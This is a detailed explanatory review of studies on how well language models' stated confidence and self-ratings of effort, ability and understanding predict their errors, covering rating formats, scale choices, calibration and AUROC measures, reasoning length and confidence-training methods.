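The researchers ran the checks on four of the 12 models: GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, LLaMA 3.3 70B and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B. They used only five tasks, because some of the harder tasks take days to run. All five come from the Standard set, the easier of the study's two groups of tasks, so the checks don't show whether ratings are equally consistent on the Hard set. The researchers sorted the Standard set into five clusters by the models' accuracy and ratings, and picked one task from each: causal reasoning,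 unscrambling words, giving the pronunciation of Japanese characters, finding a checkmate in one move, and reading comprehension.

### Measuring agreement

An ordinary correlation between the two sets of ratings would be a poor test, because it would be perfect even if every phrase came out two points above the matching number. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that models often give many answers the same rating, and that such ties make rank correlations unreliable. They use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead. Their version, ICC(2,1), measures whether the ratings are equal as well as whether they rise and fall together:

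$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between answers}}{\text{variance between answers} + \text{variance between formats} + \text{remaining variance}}$$

The ICC is 1 if every answer gets the same rating in both formats, and close to 0 if the ratings in one format give no information about those in the other. In the ten invented answers from the first section, the effort ratings run from 2 to 8. If a second format raised each of them by one point, the correlation would be 1 and the ICC 0.88. A two-point rise would lower the ICC to 0.64. The confidence ratings run only from 7 to 10, so a one-point shift would lower their ICC to 0.64. The ICC thus measures disagreement relative to how much the ratings vary, not how many points apart the two formats are.

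The table gives the lowest and highest ICC among the four models, each averaged over the tasks.

| Rating | Numbers and phrases | All together and one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.78–0.95 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Effort | 0.78–0.89 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Ability | 0.86–0.95 | 0.88–0.97 |
| Understanding | 0.72–0.95 | 0.88–0.95 |
| Pleasantness | 0.69–0.78 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Goal | 0.62–0.83 | 0.82–0.86 |
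| Self-esteem | 0.55–0.61 | 0.90–0.96 |

Self-esteem has the lowest agreement between numbers and phrases, perhaps partly because its number scale has a negative half that the phrases don't cover. When the researchers kept the original question and only asked it separately, self-esteem ratings agreed about as well as confidence ratings. The missing negative half probably doesn't fully explain the low agreement, because the goal question changed in a similar way and its ratings agreed better.

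Asking for one rating at a time gave an ICC above 0.85 in 24 of 28 cases. The exceptions were the goal ratings of three models and GPT 5.2 mini's pleasantness ratings. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the answers, because the model solved the task again for each prompt and could reach a different answer. Neither check includes two runs of the same prompt, which would show how much the ratings vary when nothing changes.

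These results make it very unlikely that the ratings are random noise, but they don't show that the ratings are accurate. If a model gives a wrong answer a confidence of 9 and later chooses the matching phrase, "to an almost complete extent", the two ratings agree, but both are misleading.

### Round numbers and the ends of the scale

The two checks kept the scale at ten steps. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) changed the scale, but only for confidence. They gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked for an answer and a confidence rating as a whole number.

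On the usual scale from 0 to 100, three values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's ratings. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, which it gave 42% of the time, and 85% of those answers were right.

The next table shows the calibration error (ECE) on six scales. Dai and Wang first converted every rating to a position between 0 and 1 on its own scale.

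| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

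All six models had their lowest error on the 0–20 scale. Accuracy varied by less than a percentage point across the first five scales, so the improvement came from better ratings rather than better answers. The shorter scale may help by making models less likely to give round numbers. On the general knowledge questions, multiples of five made up 94% of GPT-5.2's ratings on the 0–100 scale but 61% on the 0–20 scale, although they are between a fifth and a quarter of the available numbers on both. Dai and Wang cite human studies that found five to seven options best, so advice on designing questionnaires for people does not carry over directly.

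The researchers also report the M-ratio, which comes from research on human perception and measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.82 on the 0–20 scale, against 0.77 for 0–10 and 0.76 for 0–100. GPT-5.2 still did better on 0–20 when they made its output more random, told it to act as a calibrated forecaster or swapped the two ends of the scale. The M-ratio is weaker evidence than the calibration error because it depends on a cutoff for "high confidence". With a cutoff of 0.9, only a 10 counts as high on the 0–10 scale, while 19 and 20 both count on the 0–20 scale. Some of the difference between scales could therefore come from where the cutoff falls.

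The last column of the table comes from a test of whether models adjust their ratings to the ends of a scale. The prompt stated that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant absolute certainty. A model that followed this definition would spread its ratings over the whole range, but the ratings stayed near the top. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about three points. Raising the lower end to 20 made no significant difference.

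On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of each model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range, and at least 58% were still multiples of five. Dai and Wang attribute this pattern to how often such numbers appear in training text. In two open-weight models, they found the token probabilities also favoured multiples of five, which fits this explanation but does not show what caused the pattern.

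The seven-rating study used a 1–10 scale. The closest scale in the experiment is 0–10, which did better than 0–5 and worse than 0–20 for every model. The experiment does not show whether effort ratings would also improve with more steps. Models may have weaker habits for rating effort in numbers, since people attach percentages to confidence far more often than to effort.

### Asking for confidence in different words

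Agreement was much worse in a test of small models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to express their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and by choosing whether to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero. Before the experiment, the researchers decided that the three measures should have rank correlations of at least 0.60 if they measured the same thing. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

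Under the scoring rule, a model with probability p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever p is above two-thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but they passed on 27% of those questions. Either the stated confidence did not reflect their chance of being right, or they did not use it when deciding whether to answer.

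The correlation between numbers and labels is low, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues found ICCs of 0.78 to 0.95 for confidence. Model size probably explains part of the difference, since the smallest model in their checks has 30 billion parameters. The two studies also used different measures. A rank correlation can be low even if the model treats both formats alike, because when almost nine in ten ratings are 90 or above, there are many ties and few real differences to rank.

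Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, also tested larger models, using four sets of factual questions on 11 models with at least 7 billion parameters. They measured how much confidence changes when the wording changes but the answer keeps its meaning. First they reworded the request for an answer in ten ways, such as "answer the question with minimal words". The standard deviation of stated confidence averaged only 1.4 percentage points. This was an easy test, because the request for confidence came in a second message that stayed the same.

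They then kept the request for an answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence in seven ways. These included three number ranges, "certainty" or "confidence" in place of "probability", and a list of 13 phrases. The average standard deviation rose to 8.7 points. Some of this comes from converting phrases to numbers. The strongest phrase, "almost certain", counts as 0.95, so a model that switches from 1.0 to that phrase appears to lose five points of confidence. Larger models were more consistent, and the smaller ones had the most trouble when the phrases came as a lettered list.

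Averages can also hide extreme cases. One question was which element with an atomic weight of 22 has the symbol Ti. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave the right answer, titanium, under all ten wordings of the first test, but its stated confidence was 1.00 for five of them and 0.00 for the other five. The question wrongly gives titanium's atomic number, 22, as its atomic weight, which may have made the confidence unusually unstable.

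### Consistency can come from ignoring the answer

A model's ratings could also be consistent because they depend little on what it is rating. To test this, Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question. Stated confidence hardly differed between answers with the same meaning, as one would hope. But it differed by only 3 to 8 percentage points more between answers with different meanings, depending on the set of questions, even though such answers usually cannot all be right.

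Ordinary measures can miss this problem. Xia and colleagues simulated a rater that based its confidence only on each question's difficulty and ignored the answer. It was perfectly consistent, with a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Some sensitivity to the answer is therefore desirable, but their measure counts any change, even one in the wrong direction. Llama 3.3 70B got the highest possible score on a question about which lens is thicker at its edges, although it gave "Convex" a confidence of 1.00 and the correct "Concave lens" 0.00.

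Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that an answer's spelling also affects confidence. They wrote an answer into the reply and let the model add only its confidence. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the main form received 11 percentage points more confidence than the first alternative, although both were correct. Across their four datasets, a correct answer received only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. The main form was usually closer to what the model would have written, so familiarity may explain its advantage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that chat models are also more confident in their own answers than in the same answers from a user.

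### Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities

Kim and Kang's main experiment tests a different effect of format. Earlier studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability better predicts correctness. Token probability depends on the text before the answer, which differs between studies. Kim and Kang varied only this text and kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label the same. They used five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets, for 20 combinations in total.

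In one version, the prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:". The other version used the original prompt, which had asked for a short guess and a probability. The average token probability of the same answers, corrected for length, was 0.15 in the first version and 0.73 in the second. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of stated confidence necessarily stayed at 0.70. On average, stated confidence therefore ranked answers better than token probability in the first version and worse in the second, although the model's output was identical. The better measure changed clearly in 8 of the 20 combinations, and also changed in 8 when calibration error was used instead of AUROC.

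Most of the difference came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding the request for a probability hardly affected how well token probabilities ranked the answers. Larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same shift. The researchers held stated confidence fixed, so this experiment does not show that it is unstable. But the result does mean that a claim such as "stated confidence is better than token probability" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt used for each.

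### Why high agreement and large shifts are compatible

High ICCs do not rule out shifts as large as those these other studies found. The ICC compares disagreement with the spread of the ratings, while a calibration score or a cutoff depends on the actual numbers. For example, a user might accept every answer with an invented effort rating of 4 or less. In the original format, the user accepts five of the ten answers, and four of them are right. If a new format raises every rating by one point, the same rule accepts only three, all of them right. The ICC is still 0.88, and the AUROC has not changed.

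Even small shifts in ratings matter for calibration. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the 0–100 scale was only 0.08, less than one step on a ten-point scale. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report only the ICCs for their two checks, not the average rating in each format, so it is unclear how large the shifts were.

The checks therefore support some findings more than others. If the same answers tend to get high effort ratings in both formats, the finding that effort predicts errors probably does not depend on the format. A finding that effort is better calibrated than confidence is less secure, because it could change if the ratings shifted up or down.

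### What a study needs to report

To compare ratings from two studies, a reader needs the complete prompts, including the instructions for the answer. For self-ratings, the reader needs to know the range of the scale, what each end means, the order of the ratings and whether the model gave them together. If the researchers converted phrases into numbers, or effort into a probability of success, they should give the rule they used. Dai and Wang also recommend checking how often each rating occurs before interpreting a calibration score.

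Calibration scores also depend on how the ratings are grouped into bins, so the bins need to be described too. For LLaMA 4 Maverick on the 0–100 scale, the same answers and ratings to general knowledge questions gave a calibration error of 0.115 with bins of equal width and 0.078 with equal numbers of answers in each bin. On the 0–20 scale, where the ratings were less concentrated, the two methods differed by only 0.007.

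The rule for marking answers can matter even more. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. When they required an exact match, accuracy fell, and the difference in calibration error between stated confidence and token probability changed by an average of 0.18 when token probabilities were measured after the bare question, but by only 0.005 with the original prompt. The corresponding changes in AUROC were about 0.03 in both cases, which is one reason they recommend reporting a ranking measure alongside calibration error.

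Anyone reusing a cutoff also needs to know which prompt the researchers used when they chose it. With average token probabilities of 0.15 after one prompt and 0.73 after another, a cutoff of 0.5 would probably reject most answers after the first prompt and accept most of the same answers after the second. Kim and Kang advise choosing a cutoff with the prompt that the finished system will use.

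## How well does stated confidence track correctness?

Stated confidence from recent large models helps predict errors, but how well it does so varies a lot from test to test. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares several ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, on four models. The table covers stated confidence in three separate comparisons, with the AUROC followed by the calibration error (ECE) in each cell.

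| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 / 0.117 | 0.639 / 0.314 | 0.617 / 0.391 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 / 0.076 | 0.659 / 0.222 | 0.748 / 0.159 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 / 0.087 | 0.666 / 0.256 | 0.712 / 0.316 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 / 0.025 | 0.696 / 0.059 | 0.670 / 0.075 |

In the first comparison, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. In the other two, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.75, so wrong answers quite often had ratings as high as right ones. Calibration error and AUROC can also favour different models. In the third comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had less than half the calibration error of Gemini 3.5 Flash but a lower AUROC.

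The usual alternative for a closed model is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In the first comparison, agreement among ten answers had an AUROC of 0.749 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.851 for a single stated confidence rating. For the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement did slightly better than stated confidence.

### When a good score mostly reflects accuracy

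*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests stated confidence with a private set of 200 multiple-choice questions. A quarter of them are "unknowable", such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The others cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation and recalling single words from well-known books. Fifteen models answered in JSON with a letter and a probability from 0 to 100.

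The main measure is the Brier score. Picking options at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367, and nearly all its ratings were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

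The volunteer's confidence was much more informative than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although the best models seem to match the volunteer on Brier score, which also depends on how many answers are right. Gemini got 82.7% right, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 83% every time. Its actual ratings improved on that by only 0.040. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by stating that figure every time, so the volunteer's ratings brought an improvement of 0.103. (The volunteer's accuracies on the four types of question average 66%, not 70.5%, but either figure leads to the same conclusion.) This is little evidence about people in general, since there was only one volunteer. That volunteer's accuracy also ranged from 92% on spatial questions to 28% on unknowable ones, so recognising the type of question would have helped a lot in rating confidence.

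Models were sometimes underconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often, perhaps because the wrong options were slightly less plausible than the right ones. That would help a model guess without giving it any reason for confidence.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tests six models on 34 chart-reading questions, each in three variants. The six include the newest models with reported figures for stated confidence.

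| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated here, but the questions are so easy that a model would get the same result by writing "98%" after every answer. Four of the other models look underconfident. Sánchez also ran a harder test, in which models searched a folder of financial documents and replied in JSON with an answer, a confidence and a list of evidence files. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 82.9% when the folder held only the relevant documents and 78.9% when it also held many others. At those accuracies, a model that still stated 98% would be overconfident by 15 to 19 points. According to Sánchez, the models in this test stated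 the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The accuracies are less certain than they look, because an audit found that several of the study's conclusions depend on how the program marks answers.

An older experiment shows the same effect across five sets of questions. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. On two older sets, all four had accuracies above 90% and low calibration errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions selected because GPT-4 had got them wrong at least once, accuracy was below 40% and calibration was much worse. For Gemini, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −1. A model that stated 90% confidence on every set would produce this correlation, because its calibration error would fall by one point for every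 point of accuracy gained. Claude had the weakest correlation, −0.69, so its confidence adjusted at least a little to the difficulty of the questions.

A low calibration error on easy questions is weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful. Calibration error on harder questions is more informative. Scale AI ranks models on its Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard by accuracy, but it also calculates a calibration error for each model from its stated confidence.

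The same problem affects a proposed remedy for overconfidence, which is to consider alternative answers. Doing so makes people less overconfident, and *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested whether it also helps language models. Nine models answered factual questions both freely and by choosing between the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. On SimpleQA, the options reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.45 to 0.04 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.75 to 0.32.

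However, the options included the right answer, which made the questions much easier. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 38 points and its calibration error fell by 41, while for GPT-4o-mini the figures were 39 and 43. Better answers could therefore account for nearly all of the improvement in calibration, with average confidence falling by only a few points. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4o was already right 90% of the time, the options raised its calibration error slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara attributes this to inflated confidence, but it could also have happened if confidence stayed the same while accuracy rose above it. The experiment doesn't show that thinking about wrong answers makes a model more cautious. A better test would be to show the model only wrong alternatives to an answer it has already given, and then ask for its confidence.

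### Small models near the top of the scale

Small models often give confidence ratings that hardly vary. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to answer 524 trivia questions and state their confidence after each answer, from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of a model's ratings were 95 or higher, although most of the models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

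Cacioli classifies the ratings of all seven models as invalid, using a screening procedure adapted from clinical questionnaires. The procedure counts ratings of 50 or more as high, and a model fails if over 95% of its ratings fall on the same side of that line. The distribution of the ratings is better evidence than the "invalid" label because this rule is crude. A model that rated every right answer 95 and every wrong one 60 would fail, despite having a perfect AUROC.

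Even these ratings contained some information. Questions that more models got wrong also had lower average confidence across the models, with a correlation of 0.50. A user who sees only one model's rating of one answer gets much less of this information.

Cacioli also tried ten phrases instead of numbers, but five of the models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right. In the prompt, Cacioli told them to classify their confidence in "the answer above" before they had given one, so many replies may have contained only a rating. The test is therefore uninformative about phrases in general. The results also come from compressed versions of the models and a single bare prompt.

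A model's stated confidence can track its accuracy on one task but not on another. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence tended to rise and fall with its accuracy on 24 questions, with a rank correlation of 0.55. On another 12 factual questions, the model gave a confidence of 100 eleven times and 95 once, although the scoring program marked only eight answers right. The scale was 1 to 10 in the first task and 0 to 100 in the second, which may explain part of the difference. One of the answers marked wrong named the right Nobel laureates but included a middle initial that was missing from the key. Still, if the model had been set to ask for human help whenever its confidence fell below 80, it would not have asked on any of those 12 questions.

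### A model's own answer and the same answer from a user

Models may give high ratings partly because the text they rate usually appears in the conversation as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests this with six open-weight chat models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU dataset. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, either as the model's reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident the model was in it. The model therefore also rated answers it would not have chosen.

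Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when the model stated a percentage, 27 when it chose a phrase, and 16 when confidence was measured by P(True), the probability the model assigned to the word "True". The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, it was 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

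The model rated its own answers more highly than the user's, which is the opposite of what flattery would produce. The researchers call this an ownership bias and suggest that a model may treat having given an answer as evidence for it. The ratings were also inconsistent with each other. Only one of the four options can be right, so their ratings should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% for the model's own answers, depending on the method, and to between 135% and 243% for the user's.

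The researchers recommend moving a model's answer into a user message before asking how confident it is. This improved calibration for every model and method they tested on MMLU, and the same pattern appeared on school mathematics, common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without options. But three of the four options in each MMLU question are wrong, so lowering all the ratings would tend to improve calibration there. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it is unclear how much better the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Confidence in some wrong answers fell especially far, from as much as 60% when they came from the model to near zero when they came from the user, which suggests that the ranking may improve in some cases.

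The two prompts differed in wording as well as in the source of the answer. In one, the user told the model to answer the question and then asked about "your answer". In the other, the user presented a question "with answer" and asked about "the answer". The wording could explain some of the difference in results.

The bias explains only part of the overconfidence. When stating percentages, the chat models were also less well calibrated than the base models they came from. Calibration error over all four options averaged 0.39 for the base models, 0.55 for the chat models without the usual conversation format, and 0.61 for the chat models with it. Most of the increase came with the training that turned the models into assistants.

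### Does longer reasoning help?

Studies conflict on whether more reasoning makes a model's stated confidence more reliable. Mei and colleagues found that it can make a model more overconfident in wrong answers, while Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that it makes stated confidence far more informative. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Mei and colleagues | Podolak and Verma |
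|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini | a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 |
| Amount of reasoning | low, medium or high | from none to about 3,500 tokens |
| How they lengthened it | a setting or a token budget | adding "Wait," whenever the model stopped early |
| Questions | five standard sets | 270 questions from five sets |
| Main measure | calibration error | AUROC |

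Mei and colleagues found that more reasoning sometimes improves calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered calibration error by 5.5. But on SimpleQA, which tests whether a model remembers facts, accuracy hardly improved and calibration error rose.

They then looked only at questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the models' average confidence in their wrong answers. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

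When Podolak and Verma allowed no reasoning, the AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance. It reached 0.80 within the first 500 tokens of reasoning and 0.88 with longer reasoning. Average confidence in right answers stayed around 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%. Better answers cannot explain all of the improvement, because on questions that only required recalling a fact, 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53% but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

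The different starting points probably account for much of the disagreement. A model may benefit greatly from its first few hundred tokens of reasoning but very little from the next few thousand. GPT-5's results from ffrench-Constant and colleagues fit this explanation. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, but was 0.121 with high effort. These scores also reflect accuracy and include refusals as random guesses with 25% confidence, so they are only rough support.

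The measures differ too. If reasoning raised confidence by 7 points for wrong answers and 15 for right ones, AUROC could improve even though the model had become more overconfident when it was wrong.

The results for wrong answers still conflict, since confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other. Mei and colleagues followed a fixed group of questions, while Podolak and Verma averaged over whichever answers were wrong at each reasoning length, a group that changed as the model solved more problems. Adding "Wait," may also have affected confidence, because people often write "wait" just before correcting themselves. Researchers could settle the matter by testing one model on a fixed set of questions and increasing the reasoning from none to very long, without inserting words that suggest doubt.

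Reasoning length also varies naturally. In Cacioli's trivia test, one of the seven models, a small version of DeepSeek R1, wrote out its reasoning and tended to state lower confidence when that reasoning was longer. The correlation was −0.41, or −0.36 after allowing for the difficulty of the question. The model may write more when it has trouble finding an answer, so forcing it to write more wouldn't necessarily lower its confidence.

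What a model reasons about may matter as much for calibration as how long it reasons. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning and answer to a fresh session of the same model and asked for a new confidence rating. With a neutral request, the average calibration error rose slightly, so a fresh session alone didn't help. When the request told the model to look for flaws, the average error fell, especially on SimpleQA. Asking for flaws reduced overconfidence in o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

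### Training models to state their confidence

The main reply to these findings is that models can learn to state their confidence better. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to do this. For each training question, they collected several answers, measured what share agreed with the most common one, and checked how often answers with that level of agreement were right. If answers with 60% agreement were right 45% of the time, for example, the model would learn to give its most common answer with about 45% confidence. After training, the model needs to generate only one answer to rate its confidence.

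The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini after training on three question sets together. The researchers tested it on new questions from those sets and on three other sets not used in training.

| Test questions | In training? | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | yes | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | yes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
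| Trivia (TriviaQA) | yes | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | no | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | no | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (LegalBench) | no | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Accuracy stayed about the same, so the improvement came from the ratings. This improvement was very large on familiar kinds of question, but on unfamiliar ones the AUROC rose by only 0.04 to 0.06, and the rise on legal questions could be due to chance. Calibration improved on questions about medicine and law but not on those about common misconceptions.

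The improvement on school mathematics may be larger than a user would see in practice. An overconfident model can have a calibration error of 0.75 only if it gets at most about a quarter of the questions right. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo solved three-quarters of GSM8K when Tam and colleagues let it answer in free text, so GPT-4.1 mini probably had to answer without writing out its working. That would make its confidence before training look unusually bad.

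Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned a general skill. In a second task, a model saw two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on either task mostly didn't help with the other, though it should have if both relied on the same underlying estimate. Training on both tasks together helped more, raising GPT-4.1 mini's average AUROC on the three unfamiliar sets from 0.73 to 0.76 for single questions and improving its choices between two questions. Llama showed a similar gain on single questions but got no better at choosing. If the skill doesn't transfer between two ways of reporting confidence, there is little reason to expect confidence training to improve a model's ratings of effort or understanding.

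The choice of training examples can determine whether training improves a model's stated confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on confidence targets based on how many of its ten answers to a question were right. The original plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. But this left almost only high-confidence examples, and the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

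When Cacioli included the other questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at chance, so the improvement did not come merely from practice with the format. The trained model rated its confidence at almost only 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and on 77% of those it rated at 95%. Its accuracy on trivia also fell, from 57% to 50%. Cacioli had not preregistered this second attempt, so it needs to be repeated.

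Reinforcement learning takes a different approach, rewarding a model according to how well its confidence matches the facts. Zhang and colleagues, who train models to rate every sentence of a long answer, use another language model with reference material to score each sentence for factual accuracy. Apart from scaling, the reward for a sentence is

$$f\log c + (1-f)\log(1-c)$$

where f is the accuracy score and c is the stated confidence, both between 0 and 1. For a false sentence, f is 0, and the reward is −0.11 with a confidence of 0.1, −0.69 with 0.5 and −2.30 with 0.9. The penalty grows faster as confidence in a false sentence approaches 1. If 70% of a certain kind of sentence are true, a model earns the highest average reward by rating them all at 0.7. This part of the reward does not punish the false sentence itself, only a confidence that fails to match it.

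Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in this way, and with a related method that shows the model pairs of good and bad ratings. The trained models were better calibrated than methods that compare many sampled answers, and about 20 times faster. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar subjects and to short answers. The ratings can only be as good as the fact-checking model that supplied the scores, because training passes on its systematic mistakes. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B are the two models that never stated a confidence below 50 in Cacioli's trivia test, so a model's size doesn't force its ratings to stay near the top of the scale.

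## Do ratings of effort, ability and understanding predict errors better than confidence?

In the one large experiment that compared these ratings, effort usually predicted errors better than confidence did, ability often did, and understanding mostly did not. Effort was much better than confidence for some open-weight models, but for GPT 5.2 mini, confidence was the better predictor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort is better calibrated than confidence, but that result depends heavily on how they converted effort ratings into probabilities.

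### The tasks and the models

Because an assistant gets many kinds of requests in no particular order, the researchers tested how well each rating picks out errors when the kind of task isn't known in advance. They used 38 tasks from eight domains. The Standard set comes from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models, and the Hard set comes from newer, more difficult benchmarks.

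| Domain | Examples from the Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | fixing bugs, writing short Python programs | competitive programming |
| Mathematics | mathematical induction, checkmate in one move | Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics |
| Science | chemical elements, physics | Humanity's Last Exam, physics, chemistry and biology |
| Multilingual reasoning | cause and effect in Hindi, matching Swedish and German proverbs | reasoning in French, Spanish and Chinese, exam questions in languages such as Zulu and Wolof |
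| Understanding the world | physical intuition, fables | causal reasoning, two tests of moral judgement |
| Understanding humans | recognising emotions and intentions | responding to emotional situations, working out what others believe |
| Known failures | questions with no known answer, unscrambling words | factual questions that often lead models to invent answers |
| Language processing | simplifying text, reading comprehension | questions about documents of about 100,000 tokens |

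Each set has about 400 questions per domain on average, and the Hard set has about 3,300 in all. The researchers report overall accuracy on the Hard set for six models, ranging from 27% to 52%.

Three of the 12 models are closed: GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The nine open-weight models range from DeepSeek V3.2 down to models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Every model gave its answer first and then all seven ratings.

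### How large is the lead over confidence?

For each model, the researchers calculated the AUROC of every rating over all the questions in a set. They then compared the best of the seven ratings with the confidence rating. The table shows the average gain in percentage points.

| | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Open-weight models | 8.4 | 8.9 |

The best rating was effort or another competence dimension for every model except the reasoning version of Qwen 3 4B.

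This comparison tends to overstate the best rating's lead, because the researchers picked that rating using the same answers on which they measured its lead. If all seven ratings were noise, independent of each other, and half the answers were right, the best of the seven would still beat confidence by an average of about 1.4 points with 3,300 questions, about 4 points with 400, and about 11 points with 50. Luck therefore explains little of the gains in the table, but it could easily determine which rating does best on a single task.

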